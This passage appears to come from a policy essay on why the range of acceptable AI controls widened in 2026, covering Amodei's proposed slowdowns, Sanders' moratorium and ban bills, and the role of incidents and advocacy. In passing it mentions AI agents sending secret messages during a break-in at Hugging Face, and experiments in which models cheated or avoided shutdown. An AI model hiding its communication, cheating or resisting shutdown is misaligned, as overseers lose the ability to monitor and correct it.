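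Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, though Amodei recommended 60 to 90, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The short wait shows why a voluntary measure is a poor substitute for the law Amodei wants. A company that waited 90 days alone would give its competitors that much time to catch up.

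Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects stopping or pausing AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. The range of controls open to discussion had therefore widened to include compulsory delays, while a pause remained divisive. The White House had moved less. When it announced the September accord with companies, the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

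### What widened the range again

Modest laws, radical advocacy, incidents and rising capability could all have contributed, and the order of events helps separate their effects. Sanders was already asking for a pause on March 25, months before the break-in at Hugging Face. His office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presented a halt to data center construction as a way to pause AI development for the safety of humanity. Amodei's call for the power to block models and the government's action against Fable also came before the break-in became public. The incidents therefore did not start the change, but they probably sped it up. Sanders' office quoted the agents' secret messages when it announced the superintelligence ban, and Amodei named the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

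His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. The employees' letter is based on the same concern and does not mention the break-in, even though Hugging Face had disclosed it less than two weeks earlier. Several signers wrote that the pace of progress had surprised them. Amodei says a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This explanation is convenient for him, since his company would have had to slow down, but it fits what he asked for at each stage.

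Rising capability seems to explain more of the change in 2026 than anything else. It can't explain all of it, because AI also became much more capable between 2023 and 2025, while the range of controls open to discussion narrowed. Leicht noticed that governments competed harder for a share of AI as the stakes became clearer. Progress may weaken support for controls when it looks like an economic prize, but a model that can break into banks strengthens that support.

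Advocates kept asking for a pause, so their demands alone cannot explain why the Overton window first narrowed and then widened. But they did supply ideas for politicians to use when the mood changed. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) cites the 2023 pause letter and a 2025 statement against superintelligence in its findings. Advocates may also get too little credit. Elmore argues that people forget how they used to think once an idea becomes acceptable, so someone a campaigner persuaded in 2024 may sincerely attribute their change of mind to events in 2026.

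Safety researchers disagreed in 2025 about why the Overton window had moved. One thought it was almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Another replied that congressional staff had been receptive since 2023, and that advocates had helped by showing them experiments in which models cheated or avoided shutdown. These explanations are compatible, since advocates can't demonstrate a dangerous ability until a model has it.

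The influence of modest measures is clearer in the proposals than in the reasons people gave for changing their minds. The employees wanted to build on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Amodei referred to SB 53 when he introduced his first principle, which would extend risk assessments to training and internal use. In June, he had described transparency laws and similar measures as "not enough" and said they had "felt like all that was possible". He had helped to pass three such laws and still asked for more, though he attributed this to new evidence of danger, not to the laws.

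The clearest link between small steps and radical demands is a set of promises that, in Sanders' view, AI companies had not kept. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, quotes pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if a model outgrew their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to their word. Hubinger had expected governments to turn such promises into law once most companies had made them. Sanders instead used them as evidence that promises do not work. He would probably have proposed a ban without the pledges, but they let him argue that the companies had already accepted the principle of stopping.

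The midterm elections also changed what politicians could discuss. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had shown they were unhappy about AI and that she expected Democrats to regulate it more actively. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected Trump to veto whatever they passed.
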